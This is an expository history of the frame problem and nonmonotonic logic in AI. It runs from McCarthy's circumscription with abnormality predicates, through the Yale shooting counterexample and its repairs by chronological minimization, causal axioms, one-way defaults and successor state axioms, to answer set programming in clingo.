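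### Abnormality and what may vary

McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, a workshop paper that he published in a journal in 1986, proposed minimizing a single predicate, Ab, for "abnormal". His main example is about birds:

- Things normally don't fly: ¬Ab(Aspect1(x)) → ¬Flies(x)
- Birds are an exception: Bird(x) → Ab(Aspect1(x))
- Birds normally fly: Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(Aspect2(x)) → Flies(x)
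- Ostriches are an exception to that: Ostrich(x) → Ab(Aspect2(x))
- Ostriches normally don't fly: Ostrich(x) ∧ ¬Ab(Aspect3(x)) → ¬Flies(x)

The predicate ab applies to aspects of an object because a bird that is unusual in one way may be normal in every other. McCarthy found the aspects unintuitive and called this "somewhat a blemish on the theory".

The 1980 definition would not give the right answer for these axioms because it keeps every predicate fixed except the one it minimizes. Suppose Tweety is a bird but not an ostrich, and consider a model in which she doesn't fly. She is abnormal in Aspect2 in this model, and we cannot remove that abnormality if Flies is fixed. The model is therefore minimal, so we cannot conclude that she flies. If Flies may vary, we can remove the abnormality by making her fly, so the model is no longer minimal.

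McCarthy's new definition allows this. Let Z stand for the other predicates that may vary. When we minimize Ab, the definition amounts to

Facts(Ab, Z) ∧ ∀Ab′ ∀Z′ [Facts(Ab′, Z′) ∧ ∀x(Ab′(x) → Ab(x)) → ∀x(Ab(x) → Ab′(x))]

Ab′ and Z′ are alternative versions of the predicates. The formula requires that no alternative fit the facts with fewer abnormalities. It is a single sentence of second-order logic, which allows quantification over predicates, so no schema is necessary. McCarthy called the general definition formula circumscription because it can minimize any formula, not just a predicate. Letting Ab and Flies vary, he proved that the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not ostriches. He checked the 21-step proof with EKL, an interactive theorem prover, but had to enter the circumscription formula and choose the substitutions himself.

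Letting too much vary causes a different problem. Every bird is abnormal in Aspect1, so a model with fewer birds can have fewer abnormalities. If Bird and all the particular kinds of bird may vary, and the facts name no individual birds, minimizing Ab implies that there are no birds. The axioms do not specify what may vary, so someone must decide. McCarthy suggested storing this decision in a separate "policy" database, but found the idea somewhat unsatisfactory.

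### The blocks world of 1986

The same paper applies Ab to blocks that one can move and paint. Location(x, s) is where x is in situation s, and Colour(x, s) is its colour. There is one inertia axiom for each:

- ¬Ab(Aspect1(x, e, s)) → Location(x, Result(e, s)) = Location(x, s)
- ¬Ab(Aspect2(x, e, s)) → Colour(x, Result(e, s)) = Colour(x, s)

Each action then has an axiom that makes an exception to inertia and another that gives its normal effect:

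- Ab(Aspect1(x, Move(x, l), s))
- ¬Ab(Aspect3(x, Move(x, l), s)) → Location(x, Result(Move(x, l), s)) = l
- Ab(Aspect2(x, Paint(x, c), s))
- ¬Ab(Aspect4(x, Paint(x, c), s)) → Colour(x, Result(Paint(x, c), s)) = c

Under a further axiom, moving x is abnormal in Aspect3 if x has something on top of it, x is too heavy, the destination is not clear, or the destination is the top of x. Under another, a place is clear if it holds nothing except trivial objects, such as a speck of dust. Ab handles the frame problem through Aspect1 and Aspect2, and the qualification problem through Aspect3 and Aspect4.

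Suppose that in S0 block B is red and on the table, B and C have clear tops, and B is not too heavy. Someone then moves B onto C, which produces the situation S1 = Result(Move(B, Top(C)), S0). Assume that different names stand for different events, situations and aspects. We minimize Ab while letting Location, Colour and Clear vary.

1. The move makes B abnormal in Aspect1, so inertia does not keep B on the table.
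2. None of the listed obstacles is present, so nothing requires the move to be abnormal in Aspect3. If it is normal, B is on C in S1.
3. Only painting requires an abnormality in Aspect2, and this event is a move. In a minimal model, B is therefore normal in Aspect2, and the inertia axiom for colour gives Colour(B, S1) = Colour(B, S0) = Red.

We can check step 3 by supposing that B turns blue during the move. This requires an abnormality in Aspect2. But keeping B red until someone paints it gives a model with fewer abnormalities, because no other part of the theory depends on colour. Location is more complicated, because a block's position affects which later moves can succeed.

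McCarthy wrote in the 1984 text that this set of axioms "solves the frame problem" for a world of blocks that one can move and paint. In the earlier example with five actions and ten fluents, ten inertia axioms and five exceptions in this style would replace the 45 frame axioms. A newly discovered exception would require only another axiom about Ab, with no change to the existing axioms. The abstract of the 1986 journal version more modestly lists the frame problem among the subjects for which the paper offers "nonmonotonic treatments".

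### Priorities and the hope for a common-sense database

McCarthy hoped to build a general database of common-sense facts that any AI program could use, even if its programmers did not know how the database expressed those facts. The facts would use the predicate Ab, but the description of a particular problem would not mention it. A program would then minimize Ab with every predicate free to vary. McCarthy called this a simple abnormality formalism.

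Shortly before the workshop deadline, he found an example that it could not handle. Suppose things normally don't fly, canaries normally do, and Tweety is a canary. In one minimal model, Tweety flies and is abnormal as a thing. In another, Tweety doesn't fly and is abnormal as a canary. Neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so neither model has fewer abnormalities in McCarthy's sense. Circumscription therefore doesn't settle whether Tweety flies, although the common-sense conclusion is that Tweety does.

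McCarthy's proposed solution was prioritized circumscription, which first minimizes the more important abnormalities, then minimizes the others only among the models that remain. If being an abnormal canary has higher priority than being an abnormal thing, the model in which Tweety can't fly is eliminated. He hoped this would become "the most natural and powerful variant", but he had no general way to state priorities within the common-sense axioms.

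McCarthy's working notes at the end of the draft contain a similar problem from McDermott that involves time. The lights in a building normally stay on, but a janitor normally turns them off between midnight and one. Either the lights or the janitor must therefore behave abnormally during that hour. Minimizing the janitor's abnormality first gives the expected answer, but McCarthy did not want to build that order into a program. He also thought it unacceptable to rewrite the general law about lights to mention the janitor.

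### How McCarthy compared the three systems

McCarthy insisted in 1980 that circumscription was a way of reasoning that supplements ordinary logic, not a "non-monotonic logic". He preferred not to change the logic itself, because there would be many temptations to do so and the results would be hard to keep compatible. Default logic and McDermott and Doyle's logic both refer to what is consistent with a set of beliefs. McCarthy considered them incompletely formal until someone also formalized the reasoning about consistency.

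He also thought that circumscription could reach more general conclusions than default rules. Suppose a default rule lets us assume that one block is not on another unless it is known to be. We can then conclude of each individual block that it is not on block A. To conclude that no block is on A, we need a separate default that a block is clear unless something is known to be on it. Circumscribing On gives the general conclusion directly.

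McCarthy recognized that the other systems had an advantage in some cases. Suppose it is unsafe to cross railway tracks if a train may be coming. McDermott and Doyle can write this as

M On(Train, Tracks) → ¬SafeToCross(Tracks)

Someone hurrying to catch a train on the other side should take the bridge because a train may be coming. But they should not conclude that one is coming, or they might think they are too late and give up. Circumscription has no direct way to express "may", and McCarthy conceded that his treatment of this case might not be completely satisfactory. Staying within logic does not remove the computational difficulty either. In the 1984 paper, McCarthy observed that in his examples, finding the right substitution for the predicate variables was the same task as finding a model. He knew of no reasoning program that used circumscription.

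### Why not probabilities?

Some people had suggested ruling out a bridge in the missionaries and cannibals puzzle by calling it improbable. McCarthy replied that the story itself has no sensible probability, so the probability of a bridge given the story is hard to take seriously. More importantly, people think of the normal case before they think of bridges or sea monsters, whereas probability theory requires a list of the possibilities from the start. Circumscription lets us assume that the cases we know about are all there are, and add others later without changing the existing axioms.

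In 1984 he added that the numbers are often unavailable, and that the proportion of birds that fly may be of little use in judging whether a particular bird can. Some defaults don't depend on frequencies. A builder should put a top on a bird cage unless the customer mentions that the bird can't fly, even if most cages are ordered for flightless birds, because the customer is responsible for mentioning the exception.

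McCarthy accepted that circumscription cannot weigh evidence. He discussed an example from Reiter in which people normally live in the same city as their spouse and in the same city as their employer. A man's wife lives in Vancouver and his employer is in Toronto. Circumscription implies that he lives in one of those two cities. But once we know that at least one of the rules fails for him, it becomes more likely that both do. McCarthy could avoid any conclusion about where the man lives by using the same aspect in both rules, but he did not know how to account for the increased probability.

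## The Yale shooting counterexample and the repairs, 1985 to today

By the mid-1980s, researchers widely assumed that nonmonotonic logics would solve the frame problem, but hardly anyone had checked. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a field in which logicians studied the technical properties of the three systems, while people with practical problems wrote default rules by intuition and hoped the logic would support them. Hanks and McDermott took a very simple story about persistence, wrote down the obvious axioms and worked out what followed. In all three logics, including the one McDermott had helped invent, the conclusions were much weaker than they had intended.

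### Load, wait, shoot

A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots the person. In the notation used here, the four axioms are:

1. Holds(Alive, S0)
2. Holds(Loaded, Result(Load, s))
3. Holds(Loaded, s) → Ab(Alive, Shoot, s) ∧ Holds(Dead, Result(Shoot, s))
4. Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → Holds(f, Result(e, s))

Ab(f, e, s) means that something about event e in situation s stops fact f from persisting. Axiom 4 is the law of inertia, and Axiom 3 makes an exception to it. No axiom mentions waiting, so everything should persist through a wait. Later accounts often call the victim Fred and add that the gun starts out unloaded, but neither detail is in these axioms.

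Let S1 be the situation after loading, S2 the one after waiting and S3 the one after shooting. If we minimize Ab, we expect to conclude that the person is dead in S3. But there are two minimal models:

| Event | Intended model | Unwanted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load | The gun becomes loaded | The gun becomes loaded |
| Wait | The gun stays loaded | The gun becomes unloaded |
| Shoot | The person dies | The person survives |
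| Abnormality | Ab(Alive, Shoot, S2) | Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1) |

To see why both are minimal, consider whether the gun is loaded in S2. If it is, Axiom 3 gives Ab(Alive, Shoot, S2). If it isn't, it was loaded in S1 and has stopped being loaded, which by Axiom 4 requires Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1). Every model therefore contains at least one of these abnormalities. Each model in the table has only one, and neither can lose it without gaining the other. (This counts only the events in the story. Axiom 3 also makes shooting abnormal in situations where nobody shoots, such as S1, but that doesn't affect the comparison.)

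Circumscription lets us conclude only what is true in both models. In both, the person is alive in S1 and S2, and the gun is loaded in S1. We can conclude little more about S3 than that the person is alive or dead.

For default logic, Hanks and McDermott kept the four axioms and added the normal default : ¬Ab(f, e, s) / ¬Ab(f, e, s). Persistence itself stayed in Axiom 4. There are two ways to apply the default:

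- **Forwards in time:** Assume ¬Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1). By Axiom 4 the gun is loaded in S2, so Axiom 3 gives Ab(Alive, Shoot, S2).
- **Backwards in time:** Assume ¬Ab(Alive, Shoot, S2). By Axiom 3 the gun is not loaded in S2. It was loaded in S1, so Axiom 4 gives Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1).

Each line of reasoning ends by contradicting the other's starting assumption, so there are two extensions. McDermott and Doyle's logic has two matching fixed points. The conflict is much harder to notice than in the Nixon example, where two rules have opposite conclusions, because here a single rule conflicts with itself through a chain of ordinary deductions.

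McCarthy's blocks world has the same defect. Suppose someone tries to move block A onto block B and then tries to move B. The second move should fail because A is on top of B, and this failure counts as an abnormality. But if the first move fails for no reason, A never lands on B and the second move can succeed. That model also has one failed move, so minimizing Ab does not rule it out.

### The dispute about logic

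Hanks and McDermott noticed that the intended model results from assuming normality at the earliest events first. Abnormalities in this model occur as late as possible, a property that Yoav Shoham, also at Yale, called chronological minimality. Ordinary circumscription compares sets of abnormalities only by whether one contains the other, so it cannot express this preference. Hanks and McDermott found no way to express it with Reiter's defaults or the operator M either, and concluded that the logics were "inherently incapable" of representing this kind of reasoning.

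Hanks and McDermott had circulated a longer version of their paper as a Yale report in October 1985. McCarthy replied in January, in a letter preserved in his *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986). He thought the report presented important problems but was surprised by such general pessimism "on the small amount of evidence you have". He suggested that revised axioms might work in all three systems, for example if they treated causes as objects. In his view, a definite negative result would require finding some general property that the reasoning needs and logic-based systems lack. He said this had happened once before, when researchers realized that ordinary logic was monotonic.

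McCarthy also denied that circumscription needs a single minimal model. In the Nixon example, circumscription rightly leaves open whether Nixon is a pacifist, but if Republicans are normally conservative, the same circumscription still implies that he is conservative. McCarthy admitted that this did not solve the main problem, since nobody thinks the shooting story should leave the victim's fate open.

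McDermott went further in "A critique of pure reason", which appeared in 1987 with replies from other researchers. He attacked the view that most reasoning is deduction and that one can write down what people know before deciding how a program will use it. He rejected several defences of this view, including an appeal to nonmonotonic logic. Doyle, his former co-author, largely agreed and called the paper "a fine critique" in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987).

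McCarthy had read the critique before publication. In his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he wrote that his own group alone had produced two formalisms that solved the shooting problem since McDermott wrote the piece. He expected McDermott to find other problems, perhaps one that would take years to solve. But he bet that anyone who invented a different way to express general common-sense knowledge would reintroduce most of logic.

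### Preferring late abnormalities

The first repairs built the order of time into the logic. Kautz, in *The Logic of Persistence*, published at the same 1986 conference as the shooting example, defined a preference between models in terms of "clippings", the moments when a fluent stops being true. Model M1 is at least as good as M2 if, for every clipping in M1, one of two things is true:

- The same clipping occurs in M2.
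- An earlier clipping occurs in M2 that does not occur in M1.

In the intended model of the shooting, nothing stops being true until the gun fires. In the unwanted model, the gun becomes unloaded before then, so the intended model is strictly better. Kautz also gave a second-order formula, similar to McCarthy's, from which one can prove that the victim dies.

Shoham instead started from a precise description of the chronologically minimal models. His logic minimizes what is known about each situation, and it gives a unique answer for a restricted class of theories.

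Lifschitz's method was more general. Ordinary circumscription compares whole sets of abnormalities, but Lifschitz (1986), in *Pointwise Circumscription*, replaced this comparison with many local ones. Each asks whether the predicate could change from true to false at a single point, which here means one combination of fluent, event and situation. The user can specify what may vary during each test. For inertia, one lets later abnormalities vary and keeps earlier ones fixed:

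1. In the unwanted model, test Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1). We can make it false, because Ab(Alive, Shoot, S2) comes later and may become true. The model is not minimal.
2. In the intended model, test Ab(Alive, Shoot, S2). Making it false would require an earlier abnormality, which must stay fixed. The model passes.

Hanks and McDermott accepted that such methods could give the right answer, but thought the preference for late abnormalities was then the real theory, and that writing it as a circumscription axiom added little. In their words, "the criteria are justifying the axiom rather than the other way around". McCarthy had hoped for a single general method, but now somebody had to know which models were right before choosing how to minimize.

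McCarthy's *Comments on Shoham thesis draft* (1986) gave a second-order formula for Shoham's preference and said that such a translation had been possible in every case McCarthy knew of. Neither point answers the objection, which was about where the preference comes from.

Kautz found a more practical problem with preferring late changes. If he parks his car in the morning and later finds it gone, the preference implies that it disappeared at the last possible moment before he looked, though someone could just as well have stolen it five minutes after he parked. Kautz concluded that the order of time often works only because it reflects the order of causes, and that a proper solution needs a richer theory of causation.

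### Naming causes

In *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, Lifschitz (1987) stated causes explicitly, much as McCarthy's letter had suggested. In his axioms, loading causes the gun to be loaded, and shooting causes the victim to stop being alive if the gun is loaded. A fluent changes only if a successful event causes it to change. Lifschitz then minimized the predicate Causes, which relates kinds of events to their effects without reference to particular situations.

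This removes the trade between the two abnormalities. The gun could become unloaded only if waiting caused unloading, which would be an additional causal fact. Adding it wouldn't let us remove the fact that shooting causes death, because that is an axiom whether or not this particular shot succeeds. The unwanted model is therefore no longer minimal. Lifschitz needed only simple forms of circumscription, and also applied the method to McCarthy's blocks world. McCarthy thought the axioms useful enough to include as an appendix to his *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987).

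*Temporal Projection and Explanation* (Baker and Ginsberg, 1989) listed the many solutions already proposed by then. Andrew Baker's own solution first appeared that year, in *Nonmonotonic reasoning in the framework of situation calculus*. He kept the original abnormality axioms and ordinary circumscription but changed what may vary during minimization.

The usual approach treats Result(Wait, S1) as a fixed object, S2, and lets the fluents that hold there vary. Baker kept the facts about each situation fixed and let Result vary, so that Result(Wait, S1) could refer to a different situation. He also added an axiom that every consistent combination of fluents occurs in some situation.

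In the unwanted model, waiting leads to a situation in which the gun is unloaded. But by Baker's extra axiom, the model also contains a situation S* in which the gun is loaded and the person is alive. Shooting is already abnormal in S*, whether or not the story reaches it. If we let waiting lead to S* instead, Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1) disappears and no new abnormality replaces it, so the unwanted model is not minimal.

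Because Baker's method doesn't favour late changes, it also works for reasoning backwards in time, as in the stolen car case. But in 1994 G. Neelakantan Kartha published two counterexamples, which showed in particular that the method can go wrong when an action has more than one possible outcome.

### Rules that work in one direction

In default logic, the unwanted extension arises from using the axioms backwards, to infer from the victim's survival that the gun was unloaded and from this that waiting was abnormal. Paul Morris noticed in 1987 that the problem disappears in a truth maintenance system, whose reasons work in only one direction. He obtained the same effect in default logic by replacing Axiom 4 with a non-normal default:

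Holds(f, s) : ¬Ab(f, e, s) / Holds(f, Result(e, s))

This closely resembles Sandewall's rule of 1971, with Ab in place of ENDS. We can no longer infer an abnormality from a change in a fluent. The only remaining source of abnormalities is Axiom 3, which applies only to shooting. There is therefore only one extension, in which the gun stays loaded during the wait, Axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal for Alive, and the victim dies.

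The drawback appears when new information contradicts the prediction. Suppose we learn that the gun was not loaded in S2. The default still lets us infer that it was loaded, because nothing implies Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1). This contradicts the new fact, so the theory has no extension unless we also add the abnormality by hand.

Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott used a default only for "not Ab", so their argument did not show that Reiter's own frame default fails, which applies directly to fluents. However, simply substituting Reiter's rule would not have been enough. Suppose the effect of shooting is still an ordinary implication:

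Holds(Loaded, s) → ¬Holds(Alive, Result(Shoot, s))

We can use the frame default to conclude that the victim stays alive through S3. The implication then gives ¬Holds(Loaded, S2), which blocks us from using the default to conclude that the gun stays loaded, so the unwanted extension returns even without Ab.

The remedy is to write the effect as a one-way rule, a default with no justification:

Holds(Loaded, s) : / ¬Holds(Alive, Result(Shoot, s))

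From a loaded gun we may infer death, but from survival we may not infer an unloaded gun. Now apply Reiter's test to a consistent set E in which the victim is alive in S3:

1. E must contain Holds(Loaded, S1), by the axiom about loading.
2. If E contains ¬Holds(Loaded, S2), it fails the test, because no fact or rule can derive that sentence.
3. If E does not contain ¬Holds(Loaded, S2), the frame default applies and the gun is loaded in S2. The one-way rule then gives ¬Holds(Alive, S3), which is not in E, so E fails again.

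The only extension is the one in which the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. Reiter's 1980 default therefore works on this example without any preference for late changes, as long as the effects are also rules. Surprises are again hard to handle, because this theory has no extension if we add the fact that the victim survived.

### Listing every cause of change

Others avoided defaults by using Haas and Schubert's method, which lists the actions that could have caused each change. For example, if a robot is no longer holding an object, it must have taken one of a few actions. In Alice's room, where entering is the only action, the axioms are that anyone who was outside and is now inside must have entered, and that nobody goes from inside to outside. These axioms, called explanation closure axioms, imply that Alice is still in the room after Bob enters.

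In 1991 Reiter combined effect axioms and explanation closure into a single formula for each fluent, called a successor state axiom. For a fluent f it has the form

Holds(f, Result(e, s)) ↔ γ⁺(e, s) ∨ (Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(e, s))

γ⁺(e, s) stands for all the conditions under which event e makes the fluent f true, and γ⁻(e, s) for those under which it makes f false. A fluent is true after an event if the event made it true, or if it was already true and the event did not make it false. Reiter's full version applies only when the event is possible in s.

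For the shooting story, the axioms are:

- Holds(Loaded, Result(e, s)) ↔ e = Load ∨ Holds(Loaded, s)
- Holds(Alive, Result(e, s)) ↔ Holds(Alive, s) ∧ ¬(e = Shoot ∧ Holds(Loaded, s))

The first axiom implies that the gun is loaded in S1, and therefore in S2. The second then implies that the victim is not alive in S3. Every step is a classical deduction, and there are no competing models of what happens to the gun. A domain with ten fluents needs ten such axioms regardless of the number of actions, but each axiom must mention every action that affects its fluent.

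As with Schubert's method, the list of causes must be complete from the start. The first axiom above implies that nothing ever unloads a gun, so adding an Unload action means rewriting the axiom. Reiter acknowledged such limits by calling the method a simple solution "(sometimes)" in his title.

Still, the approach handles more problems than the debate of the 1980s suggested. Sandewall had designed about a dozen problems to challenge nonmonotonic logics of action, including a version of the Yale shooting problem with a turkey. In a later paper on explanation closure, Schubert solved them mostly without nonmonotonic reasoning. He accepted that widespread uncertainty and the qualification problem, among other reasons, ultimately justify using nonmonotonic or probabilistic logics.

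### The frame default in answer set programming

In 1987 the frame default had few prospects. Nobody had used it to describe a specific domain, there was no software for testing it, and explanation closure seemed to make it unnecessary. Lifschitz traces its recovery to Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux's discovery that same year that Prolog rules correspond to Reiter's defaults. For example, the rule "p(c) if p(a) and not p(b)" corresponds to a default with prerequisite p(a), justification ¬p(b) and conclusion p(c). Prolog was therefore already a partial implementation of default logic in 1980, though nobody had thought of using it that way.

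Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz developed the connection into a language with two kinds of negation. "¬p" means that p is false, and "not p" means that the program does not yield p. The acceptable sets of conclusions are called answer sets, and they correspond to the extensions of the matching default theory. In this language, the frame default becomes

Holds(f, Result(e, s)) ← Holds(f, s), not ¬Holds(f, Result(e, s))

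The arrow works in only one direction, so a programmer who writes the effects of actions in this language is already writing the one-way rules that the shooting example requires.

Prolog itself could not handle all such programs. Given Sandewall's old pair of rivals, "p if not q" and "q if not p", it runs until it exhausts its memory. Answer set solvers such as smodels, dlv and clingo return both answer sets. They first replace the variables with particular objects, simplifying the program as they go, and then search for answer sets with techniques from fast solvers for propositional logic. The shooting story fits in a few lines of clingo's input language:

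```
holds(alive,0).
occurs(load,0). occurs(wait,1). occurs(shoot,2).
holds(loaded,T+1) :- occurs(load,T).
-holds(alive,T+1) :- occurs(shoot,T), holds(loaded,T).
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), occurs(E,T), not -holds(F,T+1).
```

The last line is the frame default, with numbered times in place of situations. The program has one answer set, in which the gun is still loaded at time 2 and the victim is not alive at time 3. To plan, one leaves the events open and has the solver find an answer set in which the goal is true at the end.

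Lifschitz's main example of practical use is the RCS Advisor, a program from 2001 for the Space Shuttle's Reaction Control System, which manoeuvred the shuttle in space. The program checked whether the crew could still carry out a manoeuvre when several parts had failed. One of its rules is a frame default for wires, under which a signal keeps its value unless the program derives a different one.

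The developers had a good reason not to use explanation closure. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position, and every other change follows from rules about how the system's parts are connected. With the frame default, they could describe the direct effect and have the solver derive the rest. Explanation closure would have required them to trace every indirect cause of every change, and extending the method to such cases is not straightforward.

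Researchers are still working on the underlying language. Vladimir Lifschitz's publication list at the University of Texas at Austin includes several 2026 papers on logic programs in general. One, written with Jorge Fandinno, is about proof systems for programs that count, and another is about when one program can safely replace another.
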